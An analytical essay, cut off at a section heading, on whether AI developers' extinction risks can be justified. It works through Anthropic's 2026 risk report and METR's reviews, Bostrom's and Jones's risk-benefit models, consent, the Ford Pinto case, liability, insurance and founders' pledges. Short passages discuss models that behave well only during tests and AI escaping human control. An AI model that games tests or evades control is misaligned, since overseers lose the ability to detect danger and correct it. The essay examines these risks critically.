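In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the models it had in mid-July, including one it used only internally. It judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, gives the previous rating as "very low".

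Three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought it was probably true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing from it.

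If that is right, it would be unfair to call Anthropic reckless about extinction just for having the July models, no matter how dangerous their successors turn out to be.

But the low rating depends on limits to the models' capabilities that will not last, so it doesn't show that later models will be safe. Anthropic's assessment relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

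Tests may not reveal when a model has become dangerous. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use, and that a sufficiently clever model could behave well only during tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

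Passing a weak safety test should lower a developer's estimate of the risk only slightly. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company's tests would catch only one dangerous model in five. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 80 of those would pass, along with the 900 safe ones. If the model passes, he should still think there is about an 8% chance that it is dangerous. He can't honestly conclude that the tests have shown it to be safe.

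Checking a model just before its release also misses anything it has already done inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found it more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals than to assess a single model when it reaches the public. Company-wide assessment is also better suited to the most important decisions. An engineer may decide only whether to ship a particular model, but a chief executive also decides whether the company should keep building more capable ones. The relevant risk for that decision is the risk of the whole programme.

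An estimate of the risk from releasing a model has to include its effect on the dangers of later models, even if the developer thinks he can always stop later. The release may earn the money for the next model, help to design it, or frighten a competitor into cutting corners. It may also reduce later dangers, if researchers learn from the model how to control its successors. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone by itself, but raises the chance that a later model will do so by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the first risk is 8,000 expected deaths and the second is eight million.

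## Can large benefits justify risking people who have not agreed?

A developer can admit that the danger is large and still deny being reckless by arguing that the benefits justify the risk. The drafters of the Model Penal Code reasoned this way about a surgeon who performs a probably fatal operation on a patient with no safer chance of survival. Some defenders of AI development similarly argue that we are all going to die anyway, and that AI might be able to prevent it.

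### The case for going ahead

Dario Amodei described the hoped-for benefits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, which he called the "compressed 21st century" (reproduced in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). Someone with a slow-growing cancer has an interest in whether he is right.

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is less impressed by the remedies. Amodei discusses AI that escapes control, people who misuse it, concentrated power, lost jobs and dangers nobody has thought of yet, and Häggström finds the list almost overwhelming.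 Yet Amodei insists that developers must keep making AI more capable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about human extinction, has tried to work out whether the benefits of superintelligence are worth the dangers. Critics often compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation he has only months to live. Bostrom answers the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by remarking that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as about 170,000 people do every day.

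### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people now alive have 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. Someone who faced the same risk every year would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

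Now suppose that the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately and otherwise gives everyone those 1,400 years. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival, 1 − *x*, has to be more than one in 35. So launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%.

Much of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the condition would become (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. That is still far above the 10% risk that some people at Anthropic fear. At a 10% risk, AI would only have to raise the average remaining life from 40 years to about 44.4 to break even.

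One objection is that nobody values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. Bostrom agrees that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. In some of his later calculations, he therefore gives additional years less and less value, using a rate from health economics. Applying that rate to fixed lifespans of 40, 60 and 1,400 years lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, and the 33% limit to about 26%.

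Bostrom openly limits his analysis to people who are already alive, and mostly to the length and quality of their lives. He leaves future generations for another paper, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström complains that this lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that he chose to publish first. That seems a little harsh, since philosophers often work out one view at a time. But a developer who relies on Bostrom's calculation can't set future generations aside, because launching a superintelligence would put them at risk too.

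### When waiting makes it safer

The surgeon might also tell his patient to come back next year, when the operation will be less dangerous. Bostrom's next model allows for this. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk if someone launches today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance afterwards. The waiting time that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is

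*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19%. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, again until the risk is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by about two percentage points, but the wait itself would lower their chance of living to see a successful launch by about the same amount.

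The level of risk at which people should launch depends heavily on how fast research makes AI safer. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it is about 3%. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, they should launch once it is below about 69%. So the more slowly research makes AI safer, the more danger everyone should accept. This follows if the only aim is for as many people alive today as possible to survive until the cures arrive, but it is an uncomfortable principle to offer the people in danger.

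The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of life expectancy into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The real rate is lower because so many people are young. Using that rate in the example where research reduces the risk by a tenth each year lowers the risk level at which delay should end from 19% to about 6%. On these assumptions, a developer who puts the risk at 10% should wait a few years, even if only people alive today count.

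Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built a system that could be launched, because researchers can then study that system itself instead of its predecessors. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

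Bostrom's advice to speed up and then pause is hard to follow, because a company can pause only for as long as it is ahead of its competitors, and he thinks the current lead is a few months. A company that speeds up and then finds that it can't pause without falling behind has followed only the dangerous part of his advice.

### The fourth television

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In his simpler model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society has to decide how long to run the AI before switching it off. Jones says the 1% is made up, and he chose the high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

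Jones weighs another year of AI-driven growth against the lives it puts at risk. The year adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. He estimates that in the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money.

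The answer depends on how fast welfare rises with consumption. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. If welfare increases with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of income is as good as the last, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious assumption that economists often make, in which extra money loses its value faster, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk. An even more cautious assumption lowers that risk to 2%. If the annual chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should switch the AI off at once under all three assumptions. Jones (2025) explains in slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that rich people need more years to enjoy the televisions they have.

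AI might give people longer lives, a benefit that Jones says is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. In his second model, the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Under the two cautious assumptions, people should accept a risk of 4.9% or 1.9% in return for faster growth alone. Even infinite wealth raises the lower figure only to 2.6%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risks rise to 29% and 26.5%.

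A developer who expects a 10% chance of extinction has a poor case for proceeding if AI will mainly make people richer, and a much better one if it will cure most diseases. Jones and Bostrom agree that the argument for taking large risks depends mostly on medicine. A company that makes its money from office software would have to explain how that work brings the cures closer.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, it can rise above 90%, because Jones adds up everyone's welfare and longer lives for every later generation come to an enormous total. Someone who worries about the unborn may conclude that adding up welfare this way is a bad way to protect them.

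### Nobody has asked the patient

Bostrom's heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. It would be wrong for a surgeon to operate on him in his sleep without his consent, even if she had correctly calculated that the operation would add years to his life expectancy. A competent adult may refuse even an operation that would almost certainly save his life. Raising someone's life expectancy is therefore generally not enough to justify risking his life without asking him.

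Doctors operate on unconscious patients in emergencies only because they can't ask and have reason to think the patient would agree. That exception doesn't cover most of humanity, who are conscious and can be asked. Häggström points out that even the taxi driver who wanted to jump the canal bridge asked his passengers first, whereas Sam Altman has asked few if any of the eight billion people his company may be endangering.

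Häggström doubts the argument, which a developer might make, that people would agree to the risk if they understood what AI could do for them. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom also accepts that people's stated preferences may differ from what is good for them under Bostrom's own model. Häggström calls it paternalism to insist that the public is confused about its own interests, and he objects to it, though not to all paternalism.

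It is also risky to assume that people who agree to one danger agree to another. Alexander and Ferzan imagined Frankie driving carefully to the house of someone she plans to murder. Simons thinks that if she instead walked there with a gun strapped to her back, the public would be much less likely to agree to the risk, even if the gun were no more likely than the car to kill a bystander. Similarly, people who put up with the risks of traffic have not thereby agreed to those of superintelligence, even if a developer could show that the risks were equal.

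Asking everyone would not solve the problem. If each of eight billion people had a veto, somebody would certainly use it, and the same rule would have stopped most large projects in history. Any weaker rule would expose some people to the risk without their agreement. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks such a rule should not be called informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

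In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He had earlier called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. Requiring a majority is more practical than giving everyone a veto, but a majority can't consent for everyone else. If 60% of the world said yes, 3.2 billion people would still be in danger against their will. We accept majority decisions about speed limits partly because the danger to each person is small and the losers can try again at the next election, which would be impossible after human extinction.

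A vote would still be much better than an executive's guess about what people want. The developer would have to explain the danger to voters and stop if they were not persuaded. Without a vote, the developer can't claim that the public has agreed, and the benefits alone have to justify the risk.

A ban on superintelligence might deprive dying patients of their only hope, and most of them will not have agreed to it either. This is a serious complaint, so refusing to build AI isn't automatically the considerate choice. But while dying patients usually have a claim to our help, that doesn't normally entitle a doctor to endanger people in the next ward, however much the patients might gain.

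### Is it fair to each person?

Hansson has proposed a condition that does not require everyone's agreement. He thinks each of us has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Other people's cars endanger me, for example, but I may drive too, and even if I don't, I rely on ambulances and deliveries. A factory that poisons the village downstream to benefit customers elsewhere does not meet the condition, however much those customers gain.

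Superintelligence could meet part of this condition if it brought longer lives to everyone it had endangered. Fairness is harder to establish. Drivers all impose roughly the same danger on one another and obey rules they had some part in making. A handful of AI companies, by contrast, are endangering everyone else, and hardly anyone is endangering them in return. Larger benefits alone would not make this arrangement fairer, but public control over how fast the companies develop AI might.

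Contractualists also look at what is owed to each person. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists decide what people could reasonably reject by comparing individual complaints instead of adding up gains and losses. They disagree about whether to consider these complaints before or after the outcome is known.

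A vaccine might protect children from a painful but harmless illness and kill one child in ten million. Before anyone is vaccinated, each child may be better off taking the risk, so no child has a complaint. Afterwards, one child is dead, and no other child has gained anything comparable. Contractualists who assess complaints beforehand (the *ex ante* view) can allow the vaccine, while those who consider the eventual victim (the *ex post* view) have reason to forbid it. But the *ex post* view also seems to forbid much of ordinary life, including most holiday flights.

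Simons discusses a case that favours the *ex ante* view. A rich madman gives away thousands of plane tickets, hoping that some of the recipients will crash. The planes are as safe as any others, and the recipients are delighted. Simons thinks that giving away the tickets might well be justifiable, because each recipient can expect to benefit. However, the recipients can refuse to fly, while the public cannot opt out of the risks of AI development.

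Extinction differs from the vaccine because everyone shares the same fate. Everyone has a complaint if superintelligence kills us all, and no one does if it cures everyone, so there are no winners and losers to compare *ex post*. The natural way to weigh such a complaint is by how likely it is to arise, which means judging the risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Bostrom's argument therefore fits contractualism better than one might expect, provided that success would benefit everyone.

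In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In his simplest model, then, a 10% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing a random 10% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years each, so if the model permits the first, it also permits the second. Few of us would allow a company to kill 800 million people on those terms, even if it chose them by a fair lottery. Jones notes that his own model also treats the two cases alike, but that many people are instinctively more cautious about extinction, which leaves no survivors and no future generations.

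If killing 800 million people would be monstrous, and a 10% chance of extinction is at least as bad, then the developer can't justify that chance by pointing to life expectancy. Bostrom's defenders could deny that the risk is as bad as the killing, because when everyone faces the same danger, nobody is sacrificed for anybody else's benefit, and there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Those differences matter, but they would have to matter a great deal to make the risk permissible if the killing would be monstrous.

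### Killing one to save five

Bostrom and Jones both assume that doubling the probability of a death exactly doubles the justification needed. But Simons holds that it is worse for the driver speeding to hospital to knowingly kill one pedestrian to save five passengers than to take a 20% risk of killing one to save one. If this is right, the justification needed may grow faster than the probability of killing someone.

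To apply this to Bostrom's result, we can separate the years people might lose from the years they might gain. At a 97% risk, the average person loses 38.8 expected years of the life they already had and gains 40.8 from the chance of living to 1,400. The gain is only about 5% larger than the loss, so the case for launching fails if taking years from people is even slightly worse than failing to give them more. Someone who launched at that risk would also be almost certain that they were about to kill everyone. The 97% limit is therefore the least credible part of Bostrom's argument.

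At a 10% risk, the average person loses four expected years and gains 1,224, or about 306 for each year lost. Simons' point makes little difference to a ratio that large. But if successful AI gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, they would gain 18 expected years for the same four, or 4.5 for each year lost. That is less than the five to one in Simons' hospital example, although the risk here is much further from certainty. So a developer who hopes for ordinary medical progress has a much weaker justification than one who expects an end to ageing.

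The comparison with the driver is slightly unfair to developers, because the pedestrian gets nothing from the passengers' survival, whereas the people AI might kill are also the people it might cure. In this respect developers are more like the surgeon, who risks a patient's life for the patient's own sake but normally has to ask the patient first.

### Compared with what?

The surgeon in the drafters' example also had no safer operation to offer. Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing superintelligence today with never building it, and few people want to choose between those two. To Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. A developer who shows only that launching now is better than never launching has not answered the people who want it to wait.

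Simons takes an example from Alexander and Ferzan that helps explain why. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can send it down track A, where it will kill two, or track B, where it will kill one. Alexander and Ferzan worry that if the law insisted on track B, the bystander might do nothing and let all five die. Simons replies that this worry is about incentives and has little to do with what the bystander deserves. He has tentatively suggested elsewhere that someone who chooses to intervene may no longer be able to object to a requirement to choose the least harmful option. That seems right as a matter of regard for others, because choosing track A kills an extra person for nothing. Similarly, a developer who launches AI now may do better than one who never launches it, but still endanger people for no good reason if a short delay would make it much safer.

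How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Each percentage point of that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year. So even if superintelligence would end all death the day it launched, a delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk by one percentage point about every fifteen months. A two-year delay that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would prevent 400 million expected deaths and cause at most 124 million. If it took ten years to cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the delay would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

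Money can also reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP every year on making AI safer, even if future generations are given no weight. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) adds the option of a pause to Jones's earlier model. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases. If more money or time would reduce some of the danger, a developer who uses neither can't say, as the surgeon could, that there was no safer option.

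We may also be able to get many of the cures without superintelligence. Suppose we became confident that within five years medicine would slow age-related decline by 90%. Bostrom calculates that people could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence, with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would cause today. The more progress biologists can make with AI that people know how to control, the weaker the case for hurrying to build anything more dangerous.

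Developers will object that they can't choose to build later and more safely, because their rivals won't wait. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might drive the work into secrecy, shift it to militaries or less scrupulous companies, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly when it ended. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully. They also mean a single company should compare its plans with what would happen if it alone held back.

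But a company that makes this comparison has to apply it to the benefits as well as the risks. If a rival would otherwise build the same system a year later, most of the danger and most of the cures would exist without the company. The company would only make the cures arrive a year sooner, which would save at most 62 million lives. If its hurry raises the risk of extinction by even one percentage point, the expected deaths exceed that number. The company might do better to argue that it will build the system more safely than its rival would, but its justification then depends on that claim rather than on the size of the benefits.

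## Does it matter who receives the benefits?

Comparing AI developers to a surgeon assumes that the people in danger are the ones who will benefit. But some of the gains from AI would go to shareholders, some to paying customers and some to people who have not been born yet. Someone in danger may reasonably ask how much of the gains she would receive.

### Four parcels

Suppose the driver who takes the blind bend at sixty is a courier who will get a £20 bonus for finishing her round early. Her customers will also get their parcels sooner. One parcel contains heart pills for the man on the crossing, and another contains oak saplings that will shade the village a century from now. The gains from AI development divide in the same way, into profit and power for the developer and benefits for its customers, the people it endangers and later generations.

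Economists who use cost-benefit analysis count all four. The courier's £20 is worth as much as anyone else's, and the saplings count too, though many economists would give distant benefits less weight. By this test, she should speed up if the gains outweigh the danger, even if the man gets nothing. The usual defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate him, but the test doesn't require them to.

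Even on this view, a developer's profit overstates what society gains. When a company wins a contract from a rival, its revenue rises by the whole value of the contract, but society gains only the improvement in quality or price over the rival's product. Power is an even more doubtful benefit, because one person's power over others usually comes at their expense.

For people who think in terms of rights or fairness, it matters who receives the benefits. The courier could tell the man on the crossing that his pills are in the van, but her £20 bonus is not much of a reason to risk his life. Under Hansson's condition, that a system of risk-taking should work to the advantage of the person exposed, the pills count in her favour but the bonus as such does not. Contractualists can consider the other customers, but only one at a time, so the benefits of a thousand slightly earlier parcels can't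 be added together to outweigh his life. The villagers of the next century may have a claim to a decent village, but the shade they enjoy does not compensate him.

Ignoring selfish gains altogether would be too strict, since most people drive to work for their own benefit. But drivers endanger one another about equally, and an AI company can't appeal to a similar exchange of risk.

### The Ford Pinto

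The best-known legal case about trading safety against money began in May 1972, when a nearly new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at around thirty miles an hour, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely disfigured.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank could rupture at low speeds. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The judges found substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the public, and said Ford had put off the repairs after balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". They upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the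 jury's award of $125 million. They reasoned that ordinary compensation might not be enough to deter a manufacturer, which may find it cheaper to pay the victims than to fix the car.

The popular version of the Ford Pinto story centres on a memo. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford waited eight years to make changes because an internal analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed they wouldn't be profitable. The magazine also printed the figures, in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford's analysts estimated that a design change would prevent 180 deaths worth $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries worth $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles worth $700 each, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Fitting it to 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million. Many people have since concluded that Ford compared the cost of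 repairing the Pinto with the cost of compensating bereaved families.

Law professor Gary Schwartz corrected that story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, he found that the memo was about American cars in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and did not consider legal liability. The heading that Mother Jones printed above the calculations does mention a rollover test. The trade publication WardsAuto reports that Schwartz also found far fewer deaths from exploding Pintos than the thousands in the popular story. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that Ford prepared the analysis because the government was considering a new safety regulation.

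If Schwartz is right, the memo was closer to an economist's calculation for society as a whole than to a company's calculation of its own profits. Viscusi objects that Ford valued life too low. He says that Ford took its figure of $200,000 per death from typical court awards, which mainly replace a family's lost income, whereas Schwartz traced the figure to the regulator. With the memo's other numbers unchanged, the design change would have been worthwhile at any value above about $690,000 per death. That threshold is roughly $3.6 million after four decades of inflation, and the US Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million by 2013.

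Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford of what the judges condemned. The judges relied on the crash tests, the testimony of Harley Copp, a former executive who had run them, and a different report, discussed by managers in April 1971, about the savings from postponing even minimal repairs. The managers were at fault for weighing other people's lives against their own company's savings. Comparing the cost of a safety measure with the lives it would save is not disgraceful in itself, and regulators regularly have to do it.

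Viscusi worries that juries punish companies simply for having analysed the risks of their products. He thinks this helps explain why General Motors had no systematic studies of the faulty ignition switches it recalled in 2014, and why it discouraged staff from even using the word "defect". It would be a pity if AI companies stopped estimating the dangers of their models for the same reason.

### When the company can't lose any more

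Viscusi thinks a manufacturer should provide as much safety as its customers would choose if they understood the risk. A Pinto buyer got a cheaper car, and might have chosen to save the $15.30 even knowing the risk. That standard is less helpful for AI because a catastrophe would also kill people who never bought anything from the company and cannot choose a safer model.

The losses a company itself could suffer don't give it enough reason to protect other people either. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is about to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The firm can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $10 billion. The expected loss to everyone is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion.

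If the system would bring in $50 billion of profit, the firm's net gain is at least $40 billion on average. The world as a whole would still lose overall unless other people gain at least $950 billion. A board that looked only at the share price would go ahead whether or not other people gained that much.

The same gap weakens the firm's reasons to be careful. Suppose it could halve the danger by spending $20 billion on safety. That would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by $500 billion but the firm's by only $5 billion, so the spending would look like a waste of money to the firm. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the firm, its owners lose nothing more if the disaster is fifty times larger.

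General Motors faced a small version of this problem. Viscusi calculates that 13 deaths from the ignition switches, valued at $9.1 million each, come to $118 million, more than the $100 million a recall would have cost. But the regulator could fine the company at most $35 million for failing to report the defect so, lawsuits aside, keeping quiet cost the company less than a recall.

### What can liability and insurance repair?

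Courts can narrow the gap as long as the company can pay. If developers expect to pay in full for cyberattacks by their systems, they have a financial reason to prevent the attacks. Punitive damages can strengthen that reason when victims might not find out who harmed them. But no court can collect $100 trillion from a company that has $1 trillion. Judges could instead impose heavy damages for smaller accidents, such as agents escaping from a test, that reveal a larger danger. That would help only if such accidents usually happen before disasters, and judges would have to estimate the monetary damage from a catastrophe that didn't happen.

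Insurance has the advantage that the company pays before any harm occurs. An insurer can inspect the company's precautions and charge more if they are poor, which is why CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurance as one of America's most effective safety regulators. But a fair premium for the whole risk in the example would be $1 trillion, the entire value of the firm, and no insurer could pay the claim.

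Anthropic makes much the same point in a warning to investors, which Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. cite in their lawsuit. The warning is in Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the October version, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity. Anthropic kept the warning in the amended version of 10 November. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

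A warning of this kind protects investors, who can offer less for the shares or decline to buy them, but it does nothing for a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares and bears the uninsured part of the risk.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposes that the federal government cover AI losses too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that this limit helps victims get compensation quickly but does not limit the harm itself. Federal cover for AI would be useful after a disaster that most people survived. But unless the government charged developers for it, taxpayers would be paying to insure themselves against a danger from which the companies' owners profit. Nobody could pay or collect after human extinction,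 so money can reduce that risk only if it changes what developers do beforehand, for example through a fee that rises with the danger of each system.

### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private price. By the time Anthropic went public in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion in late November.

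Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledges are not legally binding and that the founders have not yet decided when to give, how much or to whom. Anthropic still wholly owns the fund and has not announced a timetable for distributing the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors may act with more urgency.

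If everyone alive received an equal share of the pledges and the fund, each person would get about $23. The $9.1 million value of a life comes from studies of American workers in dangerous jobs, who accept about $910 for a one in 10,000 chance of death. At that rate, $23 would compensate someone for a risk of roughly one in 390,000. Poorer people often accept less, but hardly anyone would take $23 for the 10% risk that some of Anthropic's staff fear.

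The money would do much more good if the founders gave it to those who needed it most. If they could save a life for every $5,000, their $112 billion would save about 22 million people. That equals the expected deaths from a 0.28% chance of killing everyone, so a cost-benefit analysis might find that a well-spent pledge offsets a small risk of extinction. Someone who believes in rights would object that saving some people doesn't entitle anybody to risk the lives of others.

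Anthropic's founders have not pledged to give up power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects them to largely keep running the company through a special class of share. Anthropic warns in its filing that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society.

OpenAI has a firmer arrangement. It began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest, although later investment will have changed those proportions. The foundation also appoints the company's board, and it will get more shares if the share price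 rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The foundation's stake is better evidence that some of the profits will go to charity than a pledge would be, because no founder can revoke it on a whim. But the old limit would have given the public more if AI turned out to be extremely profitable, which is when sharing matters most. Charitable ownership also does not solve the problem of capped losses. A foundation with 26% of the firm in the example would expect to gain $13 billion from the release and lose at most $2.6 billion. Its directors would have a reason to refuse only if they considered the interests of the people they were supposed to benefit as well as the value of the foundation's shares.

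### Is profit how the public gets its share?

Defenders of the companies can reply that the public benefits mainly from a company's products, whatever its founders do with their fortunes. A drug company, for example, helps patients mainly by selling them drugs. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

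This is a strong reply. If the firm's $50 billion profit were 2% of the value of its system, the total value would be $2.5 trillion, well above the $1 trillion expected loss, and the gamble would be good for the world as well as for the firm. But the firm would also go ahead if it kept half the value, and the total would then be only $100 billion. So we can't tell from the firm's willingness to take the risk whether the rest of us will gain.

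AI may also depart from the historical pattern, in which consumers usually get most of the value because rivals copy an invention and prices fall. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that succeeded might pull so far ahead that nobody could copy it. Some consumers may also lose their wages to AI, and cheaper products would not make up for that. And the people endangered by past inventions were not always the ones who bought them, even where consumers gained most of the value.

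Better evidence would have to come from what happens to people outside the companies. If competition keeps driving down the price of powerful AI, and new treatments reach poor countries within a few years of rich ones, it will be reasonable to expect the exposed public to share in later benefits. Falling wages and a single dominant company would suggest the opposite. Developers could also provide evidence now by turning their promises into obligations that outsiders can enforce, with named beneficiaries, dates, and trustees whom the founders can't dismiss. The public's share would then depend less on the developers' later generosity.

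## Does it matter why the developer takes the risk?

A courier who speeds to earn a bonus may also bring a man his heart pills sooner, whether or not she cares about him. A developer may expect its system to cure diseases but build it mainly to get rich. Whether the cures can justify the risk depends on whether a justification must be the agent's own reason for acting. Criminal lawyers have disagreed about this since 1850, when an English court upheld the conviction of a constable who had shot a wood thief in the leg.

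### The constable and the wood thief

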